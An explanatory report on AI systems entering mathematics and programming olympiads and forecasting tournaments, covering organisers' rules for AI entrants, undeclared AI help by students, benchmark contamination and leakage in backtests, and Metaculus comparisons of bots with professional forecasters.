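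*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that there were no formal agreements or regulations on AI participation. It also mentions an unfairness that a delay would not have fixed. The IMO publishes a student's mark on a problem even when it is zero, but a company can choose not to disclose a bad result.

In 2026, RedNote and Huawei had announced their scores by 22 July, two days after the olympiad ended, so any waiting period that year must have been short.

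### Programming finals

Software grades most programming contests, so the grading is less open to dispute. Supervision matters more, and so does an AI entrant's effect on the people competing at the same time.

A former world champion who had set and judged problems for finals of the ICPC, the contest for university teams, described an early case to Pan and colleagues. A leading company entered an unreleased model as a "team" in an ICPC event whose computers had no outside connection. The organisers worried that if the model solved a very hard problem early, human teams would assume the problem was easy and waste time on it, as honest contestants later did at Codeforces Global Round 29. The organisers therefore negotiated a rule that, for two hours, the model could attempt only problems that people had already solved. It finished near the bottom, with one of 13 problems solved.

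The restriction probably explains little of that failure. ICPC contests normally last five hours, which would have left the model three hours to attempt any problem. Even under the restriction, it could attempt the problems that teams had found easiest. The isolated network may have hurt it more, since the company presumably could not use its data centres. The champion did not name the company or the year, but the interviews ended in August 2025, so the event came before that year's ICPC World Finals.

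At the programming finals in Baku in September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, Google's solved 10, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first submission but needed nine submissions for the hardest. Google's system competed remotely, so its hardware did not have to fit in the hall, as the earlier model's did. The improvement over that model, which solved one problem in 13, therefore probably reflects more computing power as well as better models.

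AtCoder's finals also went from a narrow human win to an AI win. In July 2025 OpenAI's agent came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the ten-hour heuristic final. In 2026 OpenAI's agent beat every finalist in the algorithm division. These are different kinds of contest, so the two results do not measure progress on one task.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, left the most detailed record of how organisers dealt with AI companies. At the 2025 olympiad in Sucre, Bolivia, one company competed on site under supervision and others remotely. The organising committee's minutes mention two remote companies (IOI, 2025). There were four by the time the president explained the plan to the national delegations, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025).

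An IOI committee member warned his colleagues about the "immense backlash" at the IMO a few days earlier. The committee then agreed on rules that addressed many of the problems there. Companies had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony to publish their results, and the IOI had to approve the wording. On-site entrants could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction, while remote entrants had to say that nobody had verified this. The committee also asked companies to disclose any human interaction in as much detail as possible.

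OpenAI entered the IOI remotely. Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world’s top programming competitions* (2025) reports that it came first among the AI systems with a gold-level score, and Pan and colleagues report that it would have placed sixth among the human contestants. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's statement that nobody had helped. Pan and colleagues contrast this result with GPT-5's success rate of only 5.9% on the hardest problems in another programming test. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI's IOI submissions were selected from several models' answers.

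National delegations were angry that they had heard so little about the plan, and the president apologised. The delegations also learned that the companies were paying to take part and that OpenAI was one of the olympiad's new sponsors. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies had paid, but the organisers said the contracts were private. An organiser that takes money from entrants and also approves their announcements has a conflict of interest, even if it behaves well. In a later informal poll, the delegations voted 32 to 1 for the idea of an AI competition, but there was a strong push to allow only on-site entries. The scientific committee recommended the same restriction, to prevent uncontrolled human help and leaks of the problems.

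By February 2026, the IOI had not agreed to hold an AI contest that year. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) describe the committee's interest as cautious but open and record that it set up a working group. They also mention that 9 of the 57 problems proposed for the olympiad were low-quality AI output. In August, 386 students from 97 countries competed in Tashkent (Raxmatullayeva, *From code to reasoning*, 2026). The winner scored 498.27 out of 600 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). There appears to have been no official AI result from Tashkent.

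The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), another contest for school students, published rules for a separate AI track in 2026. IOAI's *Rules & Format* sets out how the organisers would evaluate, rank and report on the models. A company can enter a model that the public cannot use, but that model receives only a percentile and no award. The ranking marks the entries whose output process the jury verified. Only the olympiad may state how the models compare with people, and IOAI (2026) calls for such comparisons to be "in bounded form".

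Two other rules in IOAI's *AI Model Track* are less reassuring. Each company can nominate someone for the track's jury, subject to approval. Each company also gets one free entry, or two if it is a sponsor, and can enter more models for €25,000 each, so a company that can afford more entries has more chances of doing well.

### Undeclared help in qualifying rounds

Students have little chance to use AI secretly at the international finals. The IOI, for instance, bans phones and backpacks from the hall on contest days. Students have more chance in the national qualifying rounds, especially those taken at home.

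The clearest documented changes come from Canada. The organisers of the Canadian Computing Competition kept the contest but dropped its 2025 ranking, and the mathematics organisers ended their take-home test, the Repêchage. Neither case shows how many students used AI.

There is little sign of a common international policy. Before the 2025 IOI, the United Kingdom suggested that the delegations discuss "AI in national competitions". The committee thought the topic interesting but gave the time to more pressing ones.

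A supervised final does not repair the damage from an unsupervised qualifier. Suppose 300 students take a test at home for 30 places at a supervised selection camp. Twenty of them use AI and get full marks, although only two of the twenty would have qualified unaided. Eighteen honest students therefore lose their places. The camp's own exam will probably keep most of the cheats off the national team, but the eighteen never get to take it. If some of them would have made the team, the selectors unknowingly send a weaker one.

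A larger camp would reduce the harm. With 100 places, the honest students who missed out would mostly be those ranked near 100th, who had little chance of making the team.

### What a medal leaves out

About one IMO contestant in twelve wins gold, so the score required depends on how hard the problems are and how well everyone else does. It was 35 in 2025 and between 26 and 29 in 2026. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists students who won gold with 29, and the New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee's *2026 IMO Results* (2026) include a silver for 25. The 28 points that earned AI systems a silver-level result in 2024 might have been enough for gold in 2026.

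Ties make the gold cutoff even more arbitrary. vEnhance counted 45 students tied on 35 points in 2025. If the cutoff had been one point higher, all of them would have received silver, and the same proofs from Google and OpenAI would have been silver-level.

The 2025 problems were also poorly suited to measuring AI. vEnhance found the first five surprisingly accessible and the sixth "brutal". He solved the third, usually one of the hardest, while jet-lagged, and realised it was much easier than the jury had expected. If a system solved only the first five, it was therefore hard to tell from its score whether it could barely solve those or could almost solve the sixth.

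*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, solved a medium-difficulty problem when testers counted its best of four attempts. On this view, the 2025 golds mostly confirmed what people following the models could have expected.

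Even a perfect score on six problems is weak evidence of reliability. A system that solves 90% of such problems would get all six right about 53% of the time, and one that solves 80% would do so about 26% of the time. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

That calculation wrongly treats IMO problems as a fair sample of the mathematics people want done. Every problem has a solution that a very good student could find within a few hours, and a jury has checked that the question makes sense. Someone using a model for research or engineering can't count on either. A company could learn much more about its system's consistency by running it on the same exam 20 times, and it could publish every score.

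### What an olympiad still measures

The IMO is no longer much of a test of the limits of the best AI systems, which can get full marks and solve research problems far harder than any in the exam. It can still be used to find out how small or cheap a successful model can be. RedNote's use of its lightest model is interesting for this reason, though the comparison would need the cost of each attempt as well as the score.

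The exam still measures how well students can solve unfamiliar problems alone in a supervised room, and a machine's 42 points do not change the ranking of the 666 people who competed in Shanghai. Universities that admit medallists use such results partly to predict who will become a good mathematician. Those predictions may become less reliable if mathematicians spend more of their time choosing questions, checking machine-written proofs and explaining them. An olympiad tests checking only indirectly and hardly tests the choice of questions. Practice in solving problems unaided probably helps people notice a flawed proof, but it is too early to know whether olympiad results will predict research careers as well as they used to.

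The IMO has always had purposes besides ranking contestants. Its regulations list these aims: to discover, encourage and challenge gifted young people, to foster friendships among mathematicians, to exchange information about school teaching, and to promote mathematics. None of these requires people to be better than machines. Encouraging young people may become harder, because some 15-year-olds will see less point in practising for years to do what a chatbot can do in an afternoon. Others will practise anyway because they enjoy it, as chess players have done since computers overtook them.

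## Keeping contest questions and human records uncontaminated

The companies at the 2026 IMO received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, so no model could have trained on the solutions. But within days of any olympiad, people post the problems and full solutions online, and developers may later train models on them. Anyone who tests a model on the same problems a year later may be measuring its memory of the solutions. Undeclared AI work also contaminates human records when it enters the results, ratings and texts that people later take to be human.

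Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in its training data and 50% of new ones. If half the problems on a test were in its training data, it scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. A second model that was trained on none of the test problems and solved 60% of them would score lower, even though it is better at new problems. Testers could drop the problems that were in the training data if they knew which ones they were, but developers rarely publish that data.

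The more often a problem appears in a model's training data, the more accurately the model tends to answer it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed results from Hubble, which trained pairs of models identically except that one model's data contained test questions. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. People repeat famous contest problems in forums, textbooks and videos, so the best-known contests are probably the least reliable tests.

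### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The simplest check for contamination compares a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data officially ends. Codeforces problems suited this check well because each has a known date. An early comparison by Huang and others, cited by Pan and colleagues, found that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems published after 2022, possibly because it had memorised older ones. That finding helps explain why testers began to distrust old problems, but it doesn't show how current models do on new ones.

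Zhang and Stadie ran a more careful version on LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 dated contest problems. They looked at problems from the 160 days on either side of a model's cutoff and compared that model with newer ones that had different cutoffs. Relative to the newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested, which makes it unlikely that the problems had just become harder.

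Without that kind of control, a fall in scores is hard to interpret. Some problem setters told Pan and colleagues that they now test draft problems on a model and replace easy ones that it solves instantly. Models would then do worse on new contests than on old ones even if they had memorised nothing.

A second model can help separate the effect of contamination from that of harder problems. Suppose the model under test drops from 80% on old problems to 50% on new ones, while another, trained before either set existed, drops from 60% to 45%. The second model cannot have memorised either set, so its 15-point fall must reflect harder problems. If the harder problems affected both models equally, contamination accounts for the other 15 points of the first model's fall. The second model has to be reasonably strong, because one that could solve almost nothing in either set would barely drop, and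 contamination would look worse than it was.

### Earlier versions and rewritten problems

A model's training data can include versions of a problem that is new to a contest. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used an AI research tool to look for earlier versions of problems from two American school contests: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which helps select students for the national olympiad, and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

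The eight problems were mostly easy, so they probably made little difference. If a model would have solved 80% of them unaided and memory raised that to 100%, its score on the whole exam would rise by about five points. A search like this can miss a problem that circulated in another language or in a private training camp. It also can't prove that a developer trained on the pages it finds.

Testers can also rewrite old problems so that a memorised answer no longer works. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes an automated way to do this with LiveCodeBench problems. On the hard problems, the average success rate fell from 87.0% for the originals to 45.7% for the new versions. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.8% to 49.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 83.7% to 23.2%.

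These falls do not measure contamination, because the rewriting was meant to make the problems harder. A fair comparison would need versions of equal difficulty, which the testers could check by giving the originals to one group of contestants and the rewrites to another. Balunovic and colleagues also object that a rewritten problem usually relies on the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has memorised the method still has an advantage. Rewriting seems more useful for adding difficulty to a test that has become too easy than for finding out whether contamination inflated the old scores.

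### Fresh contests and how long they last

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, was set up to test models only on new contest problems. The team ran its tests within hours or days of a contest, before a developer could realistically have trained on the problems. Each model answered every problem four times, and the public results marked any model released after the contest.

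Balunovic and colleagues also used the new contests to check the old ones for contamination. Because one year's exam may be easier than another's, they compared the scores that human contestants at the same percentile reached in 2024 and 2025, then checked whether the models followed the same pattern. On the AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, probably because that contest is less well known and appears less often in training data.

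Fresh problems do not stay useful for long if models can solve nearly all of them. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on that year's AIME in MathArena's published results on 18 September 2026, and 98.5% and 95.5% respectively on HMMT. Even if those scores are free of contamination, they can't show which model is better.

According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), MathArena has since retired all its contest-based tests because of "saturation and contamination concerns". It now draws most of its questions from mathematics papers published in the previous month. One monthly edition of its main test takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human checking, and the team drops it from the active set after three months. Models can run code but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper. The best model,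 GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 80.6% overall.

Dekoninck and colleagues say a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always consistent, which they take as support for their method. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Zhang and Stadie prove that equal scores before and after a date cannot rule out contamination, since a change in difficulty could hide it. The MathArena team deliberately made its questions harder in August 2026, so comparisons across that month are particularly hard to interpret.

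*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for programming. It collected problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI while the contests were still running, before any solutions or discussions appeared online. The set had 584 problems by 25 April 2025. The best model at the time, o4-mini-high, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, and its rating against human contestants was 2,116.

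The Decoder reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 2,887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, compared with 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,393 for GPT-5.2. Collecting a problem early protects the test only against models trained before the problem became public. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have trained on the 2025 problems, so its rating is most convincing where it is based on later ones. Still, memorization is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since OpenAI's agent beat every finalist at AtCoder in 2026 on problems that nobody had seen.

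GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed signs of contamination on the older LiveCodeBench, which no longer separates the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) on 1 September with 90.5%, and the next six models were within about 2.5 points of it. Vals AI has archived the test.

### Why forecasting backtests leak

Forecasting questions often take months to resolve, so researchers like to test models on questions that have already resolved. In these backtests, they tell the model to forecast as though it were an earlier date. They usually report a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

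Forecasting models need news, so many researchers let them search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% it returned at least one page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

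Some pages had changed since they were first published. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak answers. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war before 2024, it reveals the answer to a question about whether there would be one.

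El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much such pages helped an AI forecaster. Its average Brier score was 0.108 with strongly leaking pages, compared with 0.242 with only clean pages, which was about the same as with no search. The inflation in an ordinary backtest is probably smaller, because the comparison covered only the 93 questions whose answers a page had given away, and the leaking-page test left out the clean pages that a search would normally also return.

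Search results can leak later information even after every page containing it has been removed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only in the pandemic. Today's search engines rank old pages using what people have since found important, so an old page's high ranking can be a hint even if the page itself is accurate to its time.

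The choice of questions can also hint at their answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. In a 2025 backtest that included only resolved questions, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using only questions for which testers could already have confirmed any possible outcome.

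#### What the model already knows

Turning off search does not help if the outcome is in the training data, and models can't reliably follow an instruction to ignore that data. Official cutoffs are also imprecise. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit, but Paleka and colleagues sensibly advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

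Even a vague memory can improve a score a good deal. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect with a simple model. Let P be the honest forecast, Y the outcome and w the extent to which leaked information pulls the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 to 1. The new forecast is

(1 − w) × P + w × Y

and the Brier score becomes (1 − w)² times the honest one. If a model would honestly have given 30% to an event that happened, its score would be 0.7² = 0.49. If leaked information moves it halfway to the truth, it says 65% and scores 0.35², or about 0.12. Half of the leak has produced three quarters of the possible gain.

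Zhang and Stadie planted such leaks to see whether they could detect them. They gave two copies of a model the same extra training documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Scores improved more when more documents stated a question's outcome, and did not improve when none did. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in scores at the artificial cutoff, as an outsider would have to, and found one of 0.052 Brier points in the contaminated copy. The true average inflation was only 0.024, so the method detected the leak but overestimated its size. Part of the error arose because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on later questions as well.

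A simple before-and-after comparison is a much less reliable test for leaks when the questions are forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tried it on five leading models with questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones, and the resulting advantage looks the same as a leak.

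Most of the suspicious differences disappeared with better controls. The exception was GPT-5.5's advantage of about 0.08 Brier points on questions that resolved shortly before its December 2025 cutoff. That estimate relies on only 60 pre-cutoff questions and assumes the official cutoff date is roughly right. The tests on the other models could have missed leaks worth less than about 0.05 to 0.1 points, which would be enough to reverse many comparisons between AI and people.

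#### Claims that did not replicate

*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley, covered a system that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers did not apply to the human forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, found in an informal test that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Leaks from wrongly dated search results may have contributed to the original score.

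The developers of another system, AIA Forecaster, were more careful but still could not settle the matter. In a backtest where lower scores were better, it scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record. The developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results. If leaks occurred at random, a system that looked at 50 results per question would encounter at least one on 56% of questions, and many such leaks would erase a lead of 0.003. In live comparisons up to May 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots.

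El Lahib and colleagues suggest searching frozen copies of the web, saved before the outcome was known. This removes altered pages and recent sidebars, but if a current search engine chooses among the saved pages, the bias from its modern ranking remains. Backtests are still useful for comparing two versions of the same system, as long as a leak is unlikely to favour one of them, but they are poor evidence that a system narrowly beats people.

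### Which human records can still serve as baselines

MathArena's check on the AIME worked because the human results from both years were reliable enough to show how the difficulty had changed. If many students had secretly used AI in 2025, their scores would have made that exam look easier than it was. The models' 2025 scores would then have looked too low for the exam's apparent difficulty, and Balunovic and colleagues would have overestimated the contamination of the 2024 exam. This is less of a worry for the AIME, which is supervised, than for a contest that people enter from home.

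Baselines taken from the top of a ranking are especially easy to spoil. Suppose honest entrants average 40% and 2% of the field secretly use AI to score 95%. The overall average rises only to 41.1%, but if no honest entrant scores above 95%, the top 1% of the field consists entirely of AI users. A tester who reports that a new model "falls short of the top 1% of humans" would be comparing it with another model. MathArena used the top 1% as its human baseline, and GPT-5 beat that baseline on the 2025 AIME by 95.0% to 84.4%.

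Old human records avoid this problem, but usually belong to questions that current models have seen. Recent online contests have the opposite weakness.

| Human record | Did people work unaided? | Are the questions new to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Online contests from before capable AI | Mostly, apart from ordinary cheating | Probably not |
| Recent online contests | Doubtful | Yes, if testers act quickly |
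| Old supervised contests | Yes, with rare exceptions | Probably not |
| Recent supervised contests | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, if testers act quickly |
| Recent online entrants whose work organisers verified | Mostly | Yes, if testers act quickly |

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compares models with the medal thresholds of past IOIs and ICPC World Finals. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have earned one silver and five bronze medals at the IOI. The human data are excellent because the thresholds come from supervised finalists. But the problems were already public, some of them for several years, so the model's medals may partly reflect memorization.

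The date after which human records can no longer be assumed free of AI help depends on the task. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by spring 2025 o4-mini-high could solve 83% of LiveCodeBench Pro's easy problems. None of the models tested then could solve a hard one. Online results on the hardest problems are therefore probably trustworthy until about spring 2025, while results in beginners' divisions became doubtful much earlier. Old records also become less useful because people train differently now, so the contestants of 2021 may not be a good guide to what an unaided person can do in 2026.

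Recent supervised contests are the best source of both uncontaminated questions and uncontaminated human records, but their entrants are few and unusually good. The scores of IMO contestants cannot show how a model compares with a typical mathematics student. A tester who wants a broader baseline may have to pay ordinary people to solve new questions in a supervised room.

Verifying a sample of online entrants is cheaper. An organiser could pick 100 people at random from a contest and ask each to explain their solution and solve a similar problem on a video call. Suppose 80 agree, 76 of them do well, and four clearly cannot have written their own entries. Then at least 4% of the sample had help. If all 20 who refused also had help, the share would be 24%. The organiser could use the 76 verified results as a baseline, but should report the refusals, because the baseline may exclude busy or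 nervous people as well as cheats.

Current ratings make poor baselines because undeclared AI entries distort even honest contestants' ratings. A tester can reduce this problem by using the original standings from supervised or older rounds.

#### Forecasts and texts

Human forecasts can contaminate a model's answers even if people made them honestly. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the IMO by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model that had those bets in its training data or search results could copy the market's probability and match the human forecasters without any forecasting ability. To test a model's independent judgement, researchers would have to keep it from accessing the human forecasts.

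The date of a written work is often the only practical guide to whether a person wrote it, which is why Saha and colleagues took their human reviews from 2017 and earlier. If a developer trained a detector on recent reviews and labelled them all human, the detector would learn to accept AI prose as human and would miss more AI reviews. The developer might not notice, because the test sample would probably contain the same mislabelled reviews.

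Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have assisted with some of the papers behind MathArena's newer questions, and that they use a model to turn the papers into questions. They doubt that this affects the results much, since the scores of 28 models correlate at 0.95 with those on FrontierMath, whose questions are written by human experts. The correlation suggests that the two tests rank models similarly, but it could not reveal an advantage that all the models shared.

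### Testing drafts on outside AI services

Organisers can also contaminate their own contests. All seven problem setters Pan and colleagues interviewed came up with their ideas without AI, but several tried finished drafts on a model, as maroonrk did before AtCoder's 73rd Grand Contest. Some also used models to translate or polish problem statements and to write test generators.

Checking drafts in this way is useful, but it also sends unpublished problems to an outside company. Depending on the service and its settings, the company may store the text, let staff review it or use it for training. If the company later enters its own model in the contest, rivals could reasonably ask whether it had already seen the problems. No leak of a contest problem in this way appears to have been documented, though outsiders would find one hard to detect.

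The risk depends partly on timing. Balunovic and colleagues note that developers need much longer than a few days to add new material to a model's training. A draft problem tested in the week before a contest is therefore unlikely to affect a model that enters it. A problem on an olympiad's shortlist for six months is more exposed.

Setters can avoid the outside service by running a downloadable model on their own computers. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that the best such model for mathematics is four to six months behind the strongest systems, so this check will miss some problems that those systems could solve. If organisers need a stronger model, they should send the drafts without solutions and get a written promise that the company will neither keep the drafts nor train on them. A record of which service received which draft would let them answer questions later.

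Testing draft problems on an AI model can also make a comparison between AI systems unfair. If setters reject every draft that one company's model solves, the contest will contain only problems that model failed to solve. The model will almost certainly do badly, while a rival of equal ability may solve several. Organisers who plan to rank AI entrants should therefore test drafts on several companies' models, or on none of those that will compete.

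## Comparing AI with human forecasters on questions not yet resolved

A forecasting tournament asks entrants for the probabilities of future events, closes entries, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Nobody can leak an answer such as next month's petrol price in advance, whereas a problem setter can leak an olympiad question before the exam. Epoch AI notes that questions about future events carry no risk of training contamination, because a model can't have memorised something that hadn't happened when it answered. They also avoid the leaks that make backtests, which use past events, unreliable.

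Using unresolved questions doesn't stop entrants from copying one another. A bot can copy public human forecasts, and a person can ask a chatbot for a probability and submit it as their own.

### How tournaments score forecasts

The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, gives entrants a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Forecasting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, and forecasting 100% worsens it to 0.30.

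In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters, compared their forecasts for 16 races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. In Iowa, the superforecasters had given the winner 52% and the market 43%. That race accounts for about two fifths of the gap. If the other candidate had won it, the superforecasters' lead would have fallen from 0.015 to about 0.004.

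A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so an entrant who answers only easy ones looks good. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore uses a peer score, which compares each entrant with everyone else on the same question. In its simplest form it is

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

where p is the probability that the entrant gave to what actually happened, and the q values are the probabilities that the others gave to it. A score of zero is average, and everyone's scores on a question add up to zero. Here are the scores of three invented forecasters on one question.

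| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Peer score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.04 | 49 | 0.64 | −90 |
| Ben | 60% | 0.16 | 6 | 0.36 | 14 |
| Cleo | 40% | 0.36 | −55 | 0.16 | 75 |

Because the score is logarithmic, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If everyone else says 50% and the event happens, an entrant who said 1% loses 391 points, while one who said 99% gains 68.

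Metaculus compares two teams using a head-to-head score, which is 100 × ln(bot team's probability/human team's probability) for the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that where the humans gave the outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At a score of −1, the bots typically gave it 59.4%.

### Metaculus's contests for people and bots

The Metaculus Cup is a general tournament that runs several times a year. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from the summer 2026 Cup that includes several bots among the people. These are declared AI entries, but someone who copied a bot's forecasts into an ordinary account would appear as a person. The prize rule gives people a reason to do this.

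Metaculus also runs tournaments only for bots, in its FutureEval series. The bots' makers may improve the software during a season, but the rules forbid a human in the loop, so nobody may adjust individual forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes, which would have made it hard for a person to secretly correct a bot's answers.

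To compare the bots with people, Metaculus recruited ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on the site who also explain their reasoning well. They answered a random sample of the bots' questions, 99 of which counted in the comparison. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on questions the two teams did not share. Picking the best ten on the shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

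The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered separately in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they could use news that a Pro who forecast on the first day and never updated would have missed. The contest therefore compares two practical ways of producing a forecast, and its result can't be attributed to judgement alone.

### Six seasons of bots against professionals

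The Pros have had the higher average in every season so far.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, inferred from the p-value |

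Each interval gives the range of true averages that fit the results reasonably well. The first four intervals overlap so much that the bots may not have got worse between 2024 and mid-2025. Metaculus suggests that their true score could have been around −15 throughout.

The improvement of about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large for luck in the questions to explain. Bots had stronger models by then, and their makers had become better at building software around the models to search for news and combine several forecasts. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give a model some news and a short prompt. One of them had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th. The series has no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025, so it can't show exactly when the gap closed.

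*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a 0.26-point lead for the Pros. Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The change since spring could also easily be due to luck (p = 0.784).

Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Combining forecasts helps the bots, but only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros.

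The Pros also outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, although the averages were close and the bots' wins were often larger. The 64% figure doesn't show which team was better, even on ordinary questions, because a forecaster can win most questions just by being too confident. Suppose events of some kind happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who always says 90% will beat one who says 80% on four questions out of five, but lose so heavily on the fifth that their average is 4.4 points worse.

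The bots led by 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number and trailed on the other types. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples. Numeric questions have also given bots an advantage unrelated to skill. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which is easy for software but tedious for a person clicking on a chart. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

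### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A test on 99 questions would usually miss a small difference, so the two 2026 results do not establish that AI and human forecasters are equally accurate.

The number of questions needed depends on how much the score varies from one question to the next. The spring interval extends about 3.6 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

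n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18/d)²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The table uses the unrounded standard deviation of 18.15.

| True gap in points | Bots' forecast where the Pros say 60% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | About 2,600 |
| 2 | 58.8% | About 650 |
| 5 | 57.1% | About 100 |
| 10 | 54.3% | About 26 |

The spring tournament was therefore large enough to detect a five-point gap but had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a one-point gap. Collecting 2,600 shared questions, at 100 a season and three seasons a year, would take almost nine years. By then the bots, and probably the Pros, would have changed completely.

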